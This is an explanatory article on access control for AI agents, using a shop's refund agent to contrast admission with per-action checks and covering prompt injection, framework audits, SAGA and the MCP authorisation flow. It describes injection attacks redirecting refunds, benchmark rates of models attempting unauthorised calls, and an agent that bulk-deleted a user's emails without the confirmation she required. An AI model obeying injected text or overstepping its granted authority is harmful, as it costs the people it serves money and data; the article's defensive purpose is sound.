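# Access control for AI agents acting in software environments

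## What access control has to decide when the actor is an AI agent

Access control is the part of computer security that decides who may use which resources, and how. For most of its history, the actors were either people or programs that followed fixed instructions. Companies now give the same kind of access to AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses the next step toward a goal someone has set. An agent may read a company's mail, change its records or spend its money.

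The operator of a software environment must decide whether an agent may enter it (admission) and whether the agent may take each particular action, with its specific arguments, at the time it attempts it (per-action authorisation). Operators easily mistake admission for permission to take any action afterwards.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an agent as a model running in a loop with a set of tools. At each step, the model receives the conversation so far and produces either a text reply or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces its next step from the longer conversation.

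Suppose a shop uses a customer support agent with separate tools for reading customer emails, looking up orders and issuing refunds. The agent may refund up to $200 per order and $1,000 per day, and only to the card used for the order.

A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked. The model calls the email tool, then the order tool, and gets back the price, the delivery date and the card. It proposes `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=60)`. No money has moved yet, because a tool call is only structured text until the harness runs it. The harness forwards the call, the payment service confirms, and the model writes the customer a reply. If the amount had been $600, or the day's refunds had already stood at $980, some component would have had to catch the call before the harness ran it. To do that, it would have needed facts such as the kettle's price and the day's refund total.

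### Authority, grants and the two points of control

A *principal* is a person, organisation, agent or service that holds permissions or on whose authority an action happens. The shop's owner, the customer, the agent and the payment service are all principals. The inbox, the order records and the payment account are *resources*, the things that need protecting.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from November, distinguishes several terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *permission* covers one specific operation, such as reading an order record. *Authority* is everything a principal can reach and change with the permissions it holds. The owner's authority over the payment account includes refunding every order the shop ever took. A *grant* gives an agent part of that authority for a task, under conditions such as the $200, the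 original card and the $1,000 here. An *approval* is a person's explicit consent to a particular action or to a wider grant, as when a manager agrees to a $350 refund. The refund tool may well accept 600 as an amount, but that doesn't mean the agent is allowed to refund that much.

The *policy* is the set of written rules. A *decision point* checks a request against the policy and returns allow or deny, and an *enforcement point* carries out that decision. In the shop, a small rules service could decide and the harness could enforce by forwarding or dropping the refund call. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, divides the work the same way. An access engine decides on each request, and the harness and the network block what it denies. Decision and enforcement can fail separately. Even with perfect rules, a decision point can't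 stop a refund if the agent can open its own connection to the payment service, so Silverlock puts a second enforcement point on outgoing network traffic.

### The classical principles and models

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which describes protection as a wall around each object, with a guard at the door. The guard compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses. The paper also sets out eight design principles, and writing about agents relies mostly on two of them.

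Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that it limits the damage an error can cause. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit. The support agent does not need to change prices or export the customer list, so it should not have permission to do either.

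Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. The system must therefore reliably identify the source of each request, and its designers should be skeptical of reusing earlier access decisions. If the owner lowers the refund limit to $100 at noon, a harness that reuses a decision stored that morning will keep enforcing the old limit.

A third principle from the same list, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse any action the policy does not explicitly allow. Mistakes in a list of allowed actions usually block legitimate work, and somebody complains, whereas mistakes in a list of forbidden actions let something through, possibly for years. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

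There are several established ways to write down the permissions. An access control list records which principals may use each resource. For example, the order database's list would let the support agent read data, and the payment account's list would let it issue refunds.

Roles group permissions by job. The shop could define a "refund clerk" role and give it to two employees and the agent. In a similar airline example from Saltzer and Schroeder, reservation staff make and cancel bookings, while boarding staff may also print the passenger list for their own flights.

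Attribute-based rules test facts about the request and its circumstances. The shop's limits are attribute-based because they depend on the amount, the card and the money already refunded. Only the amount appears in the call to refund the kettle, so the decision point has to fetch the rest from the shop's records.

A capability is an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. When a customer complains about order 4417, the shop's system could give the agent a ticket to refund that order, up to $200. The agent could not refund any other order without a ticket for it.

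The case for capabilities rests on an accident that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, and Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing records with debugging text.

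The access check had worked as designed. The problem, Hardy argued, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who had started it, and could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the rules for opening a file kept growing. In a capability system, the user would give the compiler a capability that both identified the output file and authorised writing to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, later proved formally that access control systems and capabilities differ fundamentally.

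### Prompt injection

The support agent is a deputy in Hardy's sense, because it holds the shop's authority to issue refunds and works from text that strangers send in. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means writing an email that includes text the model treats as an instruction, such as a line telling it to refund a different order.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explained why prompt injection is so hard to remove. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the visitor's input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. David C therefore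 called the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advised designers to limit what a confused model can do.

He also passed on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. In the shop, an agent reading a customer's email could then act only on that customer's orders. Capabilities would be one way to build this, but they would not remove the confusion, because an agent that holds tickets for two customers' orders at once can still use the wrong one.

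Models have become much better at resisting such attacks. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's mid-2026 model Claude Opus 5 withstood all the attacks in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous model. A shop should therefore expect attacks to succeed less often, but this improvement doesn't limit how much it could lose. Anyone with an email account can write to the support desk as many times as they like, using attacks that no test contained.

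### Why agents strain the older controls

In conventional distributed software, programmers decide in advance which component calls which, and they separate control logic from untrusted data. Zhou and Zhang argue that neither practice holds for agents, and they identify three resulting difficulties.

An agent's plan is still incomplete when someone grants it authority. For example, an agent handling a complaint about a missing parcel may learn only from the order record that it needs to check the courier's system. If the owner tries to grant access for every such turn in advance, the agent will have too much authority, but if the owner anticipates none of them, the agent will get stuck. Different routes to the same goal may also need different permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant can prepare a report on local machines or send the records to an outside analysis service. Both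 routes produce the report, so completing the task doesn't show that the agent stayed within its authority. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on the US standards agency's blog, warned that agents with broad goals may try several paths and use whatever access they find, including credentials that somebody left unsecured.

People also improvise, but companies tuned many of their controls to human speed, as Silverlock points out. An agent with a database connection and internet access can copy a table out before a monitor built for employees reacts.

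Zhou and Zhang's next difficulty is that text an agent reads while working can properly influence a decision without carrying any right to change permissions. The order record shows which card paid for the kettle, and the agent needs that fact to make a refund that the grant already allows. A customer who asks for the money on a different card is proposing to widen the grant, which the customer has no authority to do. Both reach the model as text in the same conversation. Forcing the source into a narrow format does not help much, because even a bare "yes" when asked whether someone approved a release can cause confidential data to leave the company. The system has to know whether the person answering had the right to approve.

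The remaining difficulty is delayed and delegated work, because its approval may no longer be valid when the work is carried out. Suppose a manager approves a $350 refund on Monday, and the support agent passes it to a second agent that handles payments. On Tuesday the customer's bank reverses the original charge. If the payment agent sends the refund on Wednesday, the customer gets the money twice, and a check on Monday's request would have found nothing wrong. A timeout can also lead to a double refund, because the agent may retry a refund that had already gone through.

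Saltzer and Schroeder considered what should happen when a file's owner withdraws access while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting them off may ruin their work. The same problem arises with agents, except that an agent may have several copies running and several requests pending. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already submitted.

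### Why an instruction in the prompt is not an enforced limit

The easiest way to impose the shop's limits is to write them into the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. This is worth doing because it makes bad proposals rarer, but as Silverlock writes, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." If the harness runs every call it receives, a proposal to refund $600 still results in a $600 refund.

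An AI agent can cause harm without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her inbox. It began deleting her emails in bulk, and in a post reproduced by Willison (2026), she described running to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue explained that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, the step in which a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limits. The instruction existed only as text in that conversation. If the harness had blocked every delete command until Yue confirmed it, the safeguard would not have depended on the instruction staying in the conversation.

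Sometimes the model still has the instruction but lacks a fact it needs to follow it. Wu and Gong tested five models on office tasks in which the user's request was innocent but carrying it out broke a company policy, such as sharing a folder that contained one restricted document. The models broke the policy in 95.3% of the risky cases. Adding the policy rules to the prompt cut this to 40.7%, which is still far too high for anything that moves money. The shop's daily limit has the same weakness, because a model handling one customer's conversation does not see the refunds from all the others. It therefore cannot keep to $1,000 a day, however carefully the owner words the rule.

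A model's own correct decisions can also lead it to make wrong ones. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 open models on queues of requests that included refunds above an approval limit. The models had to work out each item's status from its record. In one version of the queue, an earlier item had carried the same kind of restriction, but someone had properly lifted it, so releasing that item was correct. In the other version, the earlier item was an ordinary one. The most affected model wrongly released a later item that was still restricted in 813 of 1,536 runs after the correct precedent, compared with 84 after the ordinary item. The effect varied widely between models, and for another the count rose only from 0 to 17 in the same number of runs. All 13 models were small enough to run on a single graphics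 processor, and the prompt did not state the rule, so these results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would treat a clear written limit. They do show that a session's history can change a refund decision when nothing about the refund itself has changed. A decision point that compares the amount and the manager's approval with the policy does not use that history, so it avoids this error.

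Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, concludes that any limit that must hold regardless of what the model does has to be enforced outside the model. Leong also found that such limits don't stop an agent from misusing a valid permission within its scope. For example, a customer who lies about a cracked kettle can get an agent to issue a $60 refund that satisfies every rule in the shop's policy.

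## Why admitting an agent does not settle what it may do

Suppose the shop buys its support agent from a software vendor. Before connecting it, the owner looks into the vendor, tries the agent on last month's emails, and decides to let it into the inbox, the order records and the payment account. This admission decision may be sound, but it can't settle whether the agent may refund $60 on order 4417 this afternoon, because the owner decided before the kettle cracked.

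### The two decisions side by side

Admission takes three inputs:

`admit(agent, sponsor, environment) → admit or refuse`

The sponsor is the person or organisation responsible for the agent, in this case the vendor. The environment is an input because the owner might let this agent run on a test copy of the shop but not let it access the live payment account.

Per-action authorisation takes five:

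`authorise(principal, task, operation, arguments, state) → allow or deny`

In the kettle example, the principal is the support agent acting for the shop, and the task is the complaint about order 4417. The operation is a refund, and its arguments are the order number and the $60. The state is the current shop records that affect the decision, such as earlier refunds on the order and the day's total.

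| | Admission | Per-action authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| When | Once per registration, session or task | Before each action takes effect |
| Facts available | Who built the agent and answers for it, how it did in trials, what the environment contains | The exact operation and arguments, the task, the current records |
| Facts missing | Which actions the agent will attempt, and what will have changed by then | Whether the sponsor is honest, unless someone checked at admission |
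| Cost of wrongly saying yes | Anything the agent can then reach, until somebody notices | One bad action, or every action that fits the same faulty rule |
| Cost of wrongly saying no | All the work the agent would have done | One task delayed |

Published designs base the per-action decision on somewhat different inputs, which determine the mistakes they can catch. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) uses the tool call, a policy, and a signed "passport" that lists the agent's capabilities and limits. Its example refund policy checks the amount, currency and reason code. The policy would stop a $600 refund at this shop, but it has no rule about where the money goes or how much the shop has already refunded that day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list of inputs, including the whole chain of people and agents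 behind a request and a record of where the content that prompted it came from. With that record, a decision point could treat a refund that the owner asked for differently from one prompted by a stranger's email.

Admission usually ends with the agent holding a credential, and it is easy to infer too much from that. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. Uchibeke cites a case in which an attacker used a valid credential to exploit a flaw in a Microsoft Azure server for AI tools. The login worked as intended, but no policy governed what the attacker did afterwards.

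The person instructing an agent can change after the agent is admitted. Suppose a clerk and a manager both give instructions to the support agent, and only the manager may approve a $350 refund. The agent uses the same credential for both. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking tool calls on a separate machine, therefore uses one token to identify the program that runs the agent and never uses it to identify a user. The program must attach the identifier of the latest message from a verified user to each tool call, so the check can use that person's role.

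An admission decision can also go out of date even if the agent does not change. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that its operator tested under certain assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption makes those tests unreliable, even though the agent's model, tools and credentials are the same. Shajari's system numbers each version of the agent's authority. If the trading limit shrinks while an order approved under version 41 is queued, the current version becomes 42 and the enforcement point rejects the order.

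An agent's access can also grow after it is admitted. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments because someone has added a tool, even though the agent's code has not changed. They recommend a new approval or a revised scope when that happens. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) addresses accounts and credentials that an outside provider creates for an agent mid-task, which the shop owner could not have assessed at admission because they did not yet exist. Its design quarantines each new item until a check has established what the item actually allows.

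The term "admission" causes confusion here because in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a group of machines, "admission control" means a check on individual requests. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a request to its control interface goes through authentication, then authorisation, then admission control. Authorisation is based on the user, the action and the object affected. Admission controllers can also read the contents of the object that the request would create or change, and they can modify or reject the request. An engineer who reports that something "passed admission" in Kubernetes may therefore mean that a single change went through. Requests to read data bypass admission control, so it cannot keep an agent away from data it shouldn't see.

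### Tool exposure and the refund to the wrong account

After admitting an agent and before checking its actions, the operator chooses which tools the agent can call. This is tool exposure, which some papers call capability gating. If the support agent has no tool for changing prices, no email can make it change one through the harness. The operator sets the list of tools in advance, and it doesn't depend on what any particular call contains.

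Frameworks commonly also check each call against a schema that states which arguments a tool takes and their types. Suppose the shop's refund tool accepts a destination, and an attacker's email persuades the model to propose `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=60, account="acct_7731")`. The refund tool is on the agent's list and each argument has the right type, so the call passes both checks. The customer who bought the kettle paid with a different card, but neither the list nor the schema contains that fact. The refund goes to the attacker unless some component compares the account with the order record.

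The shop could remove the destination field from the tool and have the tool look up the original card. This is worth doing because an attacker could no longer supply an account. But the model would still choose the order number, and a valid number for the wrong order would send money to the wrong customer.

### What three common frameworks check by default

Developers often build an agent on a framework, a library that includes the code for passing the model's tool calls to the right function. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), the independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic examined three frameworks: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. The study covered only whether anything checks a tool call's concrete argument values against a policy before the call takes effect, and refuses the call if the check fails. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code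 at fixed versions and followed a call from the model's output to the tool.

All three limit which tools the agent can call. None of them, by default, checks argument values against a policy.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually validate the shape of the input, and run it. Developers can attach callbacks to observe calls, but callbacks can't reliably block them. LlamaIndex also looks up the tool by name and runs it with the model's arguments. If the tool doesn't exist, it returns a "not found" result to the model and raises no security alert. The Stripe toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company, offers a fixed list of permitted actions and can use a key with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine what Stripe's own servers check afterwards.

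Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the reading of the code by giving LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The call stood in for the output of a manipulated model. LangChain ran it through its normal path against a simulated payment system, and a companion test in LlamaIndex reproduced the gap.

In the audit, Mellafe Zuvic does not claim a vulnerability in any of the three, since their designs leave this check to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic also built ScopeGate, a control to fill the gap, and so had a reason to find one, but anyone can read the same code. The audit didn't measure whether developers add the missing check, which matters more for a shop. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of instruction files that agents load from a workspace, in which between 84% and 96% of the security rules had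 no matching control in the harness. Those rules weren't about refunds, but the result suggests that people often write a limit down and then never enforce it.

The gap matters because models do propose bad calls. A companion benchmark by Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models with injected text that presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. The mean rate of attempted unauthorised calls was 0.603 across 12 low-cost models, the kind a business might choose for a busy support desk, and 0.189 across 15 flagship models. These attempts were not breaches, since they took place in a sandbox that let no real money or secrets out. But in a shop that relied on the default path, the framework would have run those calls.

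Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o mini had a rate of 1.000 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rate of zero, while some flagship models did badly. Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the groups, so the exact ratio should be treated with caution. The wording of the attack also mattered. In separate runs, Mistral Large attempted the unauthorised call at a rate of 0.027 when the injected text was crude and 0.459 when it fitted the task, so testing with only crude attacks would have made the model seem nearly immune.

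*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models with a different set of attacks, reports that attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as steps the task required and carried them out along with the real work. It still finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so completing the task again did not show that the agent had stayed within its authority.

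### SAGA, a design with both stages

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) built SAGA, a system that governs how agents talk to each other. One decision lets an agent make contact, and a later check covers every request it sends. Suppose the shop's support agent needs to ask a courier's agent about a missing parcel. Both belong to the same SAGA system, which has a central service called the Provider.

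1. A person at the courier firm registers with the Provider, and an outside identity service confirms that this is a real human. Only registered users can register agents, so an agent can't sign up copies of itself.
2. That person registers the courier's agent, with its name, device, network address and cryptographic keys. The registration includes a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy. The Provider checks the signatures, makes sure the name and address are unique, and signs the record. Someone at the shop has registered the support agent in the same way.
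3. The contact policy lists which agents may get in touch and how many one-time keys each may use. For example, a rule could allow ten keys to any support agent from the shop's domain. If several rules match, the most specific one applies.
4. The support agent asks the Provider for permission to contact the courier's agent. If the policy allows it and keys remain, the Provider sends the courier agent's address and a single one-time key, and reduces the remaining allowance by one.
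5. The two agents derive a shared secret. Each combines its own private key with a public key from the other side, and the mathematics gives both the same result without either sending the secret. The courier's agent then creates an access token and encrypts it with that secret. The token contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the support agent's public key.
6. The support agent attaches the token to every request. The courier's agent checks that the token belongs to this sender, has not expired and has requests left. When the token runs out, the support agent must go back to the Provider for another key.

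With ten keys and ten requests per token, the support agent can send at most 100 requests before the courier has to renew its allowance. A higher limit per token means fewer trips to the Provider. An agent that sends *m* requests with a limit of *Q* per token needs *m*/*Q* trips, rounded up, so 100 requests take ten trips when *Q* is 10 and two when *Q* is 50. But with a limit of 50, an attacker who takes over the support agent can send up to 50 requests on one token. Syros and colleagues measured an added 0.165 seconds per task with a limit of ten, on tasks that took from about 28 seconds to six minutes.

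SAGA blocked seven of the eight attacks it was tested against, including attempts to use an expired token, to use a token stolen from another agent, and to make contact that the policy did not permit. In the eighth, a malicious agent held a valid token, and SAGA let it in. The token's expiry time and request limit then restricted how long and how much the agent could talk.

Zhou and Zhang describe SAGA as separating permission to make contact from authorisation of later requests. This is right about the structure, but the check on later requests is weaker than "authorisation" may suggest, because none of the token's fields specifies an operation or an argument. If an attacker has taken over the support agent, its request to send a parcel to a new address passes the same check as a question about where the parcel is. A limit of ten requests gives little protection, since the attacker needs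 only one. The courier would need a separate rule for address changes that compares the proposed address with the order and establishes who asked for the change.

### When admission is enough, and when careless admission defeats later checks

Some environments need no check on each action. Suppose the shop wants an agent to write a program that sorts complaints by product. The owner runs the agent in a workspace that will be deleted afterwards, with invented emails, no passwords or keys, and no network connection. If the agent erased every file, the shop would lose only an afternoon's work. Once the owner has decided to run the agent there and capped the computing bill, approving each command would add very little protection.

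This works only if the environment is disposable, contains no secrets and is isolated from outside systems. Replacing the invented emails with real ones would put customers' data in the workspace, and a network connection would let the agent send it elsewhere. The finished program also breaks the isolation if the shop later runs it on the live inbox, so somebody should review it first. The support agent can't do its normal job under these conditions, because a refund has to take effect outside the workspace. Uchibeke notes that a sandbox can restrict files and network traffic but does not enforce spending limits or stop a normal-looking call with harmful arguments to a service it permits.

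Per-action checks depend on facts that only admission can establish. A support agent has to read customer emails, so a sensible policy will allow it to. If the agent's vendor is dishonest and keeps a copy of every message, the policy will still have allowed each read. The vendor could also have the agent send five $200 refunds a day to accomplices who had bought something from the shop. Every refund would go to the original card and stay within both limits, and the shop would lose $30,000 in a month.

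The effectiveness of per-agent limits also depends on how hard it is for one person to register more agents. In SAGA, the Provider keeps a separate count for every pair of agents, so a rule that admits all agents from a company's domain gives each agent its own allowance of keys. Someone at that company who registers ten agents gets ten allowances, until the receiving agent's supply of keys runs out. In a system that copied this design without SAGA's check on human identity, a single attacker could keep registering agents to get more allowances.

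Unregistered agents, which Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents, are a further problem. One example is a script that an employee connects to the order system with a shared key. The order system identifies software only by its key, so it can't distinguish the script from other software that uses the same one, and a rule written for the support agent won't apply to the script. Surapani and colleagues warn that burdensome registration drives people to create such agents, and they recommend making the approved route the easier one.

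*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), co-written by two of SAGA's designers, shows what an attacker could do with control of part of the Provider. The attacker could ignore a failed identity check, or skip the check, and admit users with no link to a real person. Those users' agents could then contact any agent whose policy allowed it, and nobody could trace any harm they did back to a human owner. A victim could block one such agent, but the attacker could return with another. Laws and colleagues expect recovery to be difficult, because the operator would have to verify every user again or compare the whole user registry with the identity service's records.

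## Admitting an agent: identity, registration and credentials

Before the shop's support agent issues its first refund, the owner must decide who is responsible for the agent, how other systems will recognise it, whose authority it uses, what credential it carries and when that credential stops working. Each decision limits the next. An owner who starts with the credential, usually by pasting in whatever key is available, makes the other decisions without considering them.

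### Record the agent and a person who answers for it

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that launches a procurement assistant on a tight deadline and saves time by connecting it through an existing service account with broad purchasing rights. A service account belongs to software rather than to a person. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix". The agent has no named sponsor, and investigators have to reconstruct events from chat traces and tool logs.

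The shop should therefore record the agent before creating any account for it. The record needs the agent's name and job, the environment it may enter, a review date, and the person at the shop who is responsible for what the agent is connected to. The vendor is responsible only for the software. The shop's owner may prefer to list a team, because people leave, but then each member can assume that another is watching. Naming one person and a deputy avoids both problems. If the owner skips this step, the shop tends to discover the mistake when an alert arrives about the account and nobody knows who may switch it off.

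The owner also has to decide what counts as one agent. Suppose the shop runs four copies of the support agent. Sharing one identity is less work, but if one copy starts refunding the wrong orders, the owner has to stop all four because the payment log shows only "support agent". NIST recommends giving agents their own unique identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. Giving each copy its own identity is impractical when copies run for only a few minutes, unless software issues the identities automatically.

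### Establish the agent's identity

Other systems need to verify that a request comes from the registered agent. The weakest evidence is an API key, a fixed string that the agent sends with every request. Prototypes use API keys because they are quick to set up and widely supported. But a key proves only that the sender has a copy of it, and NIST warns that people often leave copies in configuration files and logs.

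The platform that runs the agent can confirm its identity instead. With SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, the platform checks which program is running and gives it a short-lived certificate, so nobody has to copy a secret onto the machine. This is a good choice if the shop runs the agent on its own servers. It helps less when the agent calls the payment company, which has no particular reason to trust the shop's certificates. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) makes this objection to workload identity systems in general, because they operate within one enterprise's trust domain.

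Between organisations, an agent can use an identifier that the other side can check for itself, such as a web address or a public key published under its maker's domain. This shows who controls the domain but not whether that party is honest, which the owner's enquiries about the vendor were meant to establish.

Mistakes with an agent's identity or credentials usually show up as two programs using the same name. For example, if the support agent runs only in the vendor's cloud but the order system's log shows it connecting from an office laptop, somebody has copied its key.

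### Decide whose authority the agent uses

The quickest way to admit an agent is to give it an employee's login. The agent can then do everything the employee can, and the log records its actions under the employee's name. If a customer disputes a refund, for example, the shop can't show whether the clerk or the agent issued it. The same problem arises when a developer runs an agent on a laptop under a personal account. NIST expects people to keep running agents locally and advises them to use a hardened harness or a sandbox.

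An agent can instead act on the employee's behalf under its own name. The log then records both identities, and a well-designed system allows only actions that both the employee and the agent are permitted to take. An agent that has no person to act for, such as a support agent answering email overnight, needs its own account.

Such an account carries a different risk, because anyone who can instruct the agent can use its permissions. If the shop raises the agent's own limit to $350 so that managers can use it for larger refunds, a clerk can request those refunds too, and the agent becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. The shop would do better to let the agent act as itself for refunds up to $200 and use a manager's authority separately for each larger refund.

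### Issue a credential and set its expiry

An access token can improve on an API key by specifying its scopes (labels for classes of operation, such as reading orders), its intended recipient and an expiry time. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief can use a stolen token until it expires.

A token's lifetime should depend on how long the task takes. Resolving a complaint about a kettle takes minutes, and a one-hour token allows for delays in the courier system. With a much shorter lifetime, the agent would have to renew its token constantly and would stop working whenever the service that issues tokens went down. A much longer lifetime would make it more likely that a thief who finds the token in an old log can still use it. Expiry limits how long a thief can use the token, but an hour is enough to use up the day's $1,000 in refunds, so the shop needs other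 controls to limit the loss.

For long tasks, an agent often has a refresh token, a second credential it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the person again. An agent with an hour-long access token and a month-long refresh token has a month of access in practice, although the issuer can refuse any renewal.

NIST observes that many organisations run short-lived agents without giving them equally short-lived credentials. The shop might retire its agent in March and still find calls using the agent's key in June. The owner can check for this by trying the credential after the task ends. NIST (2026), finalised on 15 September, gives more detailed guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. Withdrawing a credential before it expires (revocation) is harder, because requests may already be under way.

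### The Model Context Protocol flow

Much of this procedure now takes place through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to tools and data. The program on the agent's side is the client, and the program that offers the tools is the server. When the current version of MCP came out on 28 July, developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

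MCP builds on OAuth, the standard that lets a person give one application limited access to an account elsewhere without handing over a password. An authorisation server checks the person's identity and issues the tokens. Suppose the payment company offers an MCP server, and the shop's owner connects the support agent to it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification sets out the exchange:

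1. The client sends a request without a token. The server answers with status code 401, the web's usual reply to a missing or invalid credential, and points to a document that describes the server. The reply should also name the scopes the request needs, such as `orders:read`.
2. From that document the client learns which authorisation server to use. It fetches the authorisation server's own description and records its identifier, called the issuer.
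3. The client obtains or presents an ID, in one of three ways described below.
4. The client opens a page at the authorisation server in the owner's browser. The owner logs in there, so the agent doesn't handle the password, and approves the access.
5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
6. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that the authorisation server issued the token specifically for it.
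7. Later the agent tries to issue a refund with a token that covers only reading. The server should answer with status code 403 and name the missing scope, say `refunds:write`. The client can then go through authorisation again to get a token with the larger set of scopes, and retry.

Anyone who redeems the code in step 5 gets the token, so the client has to protect against the code being stolen. It generates a random secret and sends only a hash of it, a scrambled version that nobody can reverse, when it opens the consent page. The client must reveal the secret itself to redeem the code, so a thief who has only the code can't get the token.

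That doesn't help if the attacker runs one of the authorisation servers the client deals with. The attacker may be able to get the client to send it both the secret and a code from an honest server. To prevent this, clients must now compare the issuer named in the response with the one they recorded in step 2. This protection is incomplete because the specification recommends, but does not yet require, that authorisation servers name themselves. If a server doesn't name itself and hasn't advertised that it would, the client is allowed to proceed.

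The shop needs each token tied to one server because the agent also talks to the courier. If the payment server accepted tokens meant for the courier's server, whoever ran the courier's server could use them to request refunds. An MCP server also must not forward the agent's token to another service, so when the payment server calls a bank, it needs a separate token issued on the bank's side.

#### Three ways to register a client

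The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) page tells clients to prefer pre-registration, where somebody has arranged an ID in advance, if they have it. For instance, the vendor might have arranged one when it signed up with the payment company. This suits parties that already know each other, but it takes work for every new pair. The client must associate each of these credentials with the authorisation server that issued it and may not try it at another.

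Where no such arrangement exists, the client can use a web address as its ID. The address leads to a short file with the client's ID, its name and the places where the authorisation server may send codes. The authorisation server fetches the file and checks that the ID matches the address exactly. The same address works at any authorisation server that supports the method. The original proposal from the Model Context Protocol lets open servers accept any client of this kind and protected servers restrict access to trusted domains or particular clients.

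The remaining option, dynamic registration, lets a client describe itself to the authorisation server and receive an ID automatically. MCP's maintainers deprecated it in July and plan to remove it in a future version. It still works with older authorisation servers, but a developer starting now should use the web-address method.

Identifying a client by its web address is a weak check for programs on a user's own computer. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, an attacker can present the real client's address, listen on a local port and collect the authorisation code when the user approves the request on a consent page that shows the real client's name. The document requires authorisation servers to display where the code will be sent and recommends an extra warning for local addresses, but much still depends on the user noticing these details.

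#### What the flow leaves to the operator

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a tool that "supports MCP" may not check tokens. Servers that communicate with the client through standard input and output, which is common on a single machine, are not supposed to use MCP's authorisation flow and should take credentials from their environment instead. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* cites an analysis of over 5,200 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are second-hand and describe published code, so the shares among servers that businesses use could be quite different.

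Where the flow is in use, its scopes don't by themselves limit a call's arguments. A token with `refunds:write` is equally valid for a refund of $60 and one of $600. The specification lets a server work out the required scopes from a request's arguments, so the payment company could require a `refunds:large` scope above $200, but it would have to write and enforce that rule itself. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions. A token could then include the order and the maximum amount, but the payment server would still have to check each call against them.

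The July version also puts the tool's name in a separate header, so that a gateway between client and server can allow or block a call without reading the whole message. The gateway could, for example, block the agent's calls to a price-changing tool. For a refund, the header would contain `issue_refund` but not the amount.

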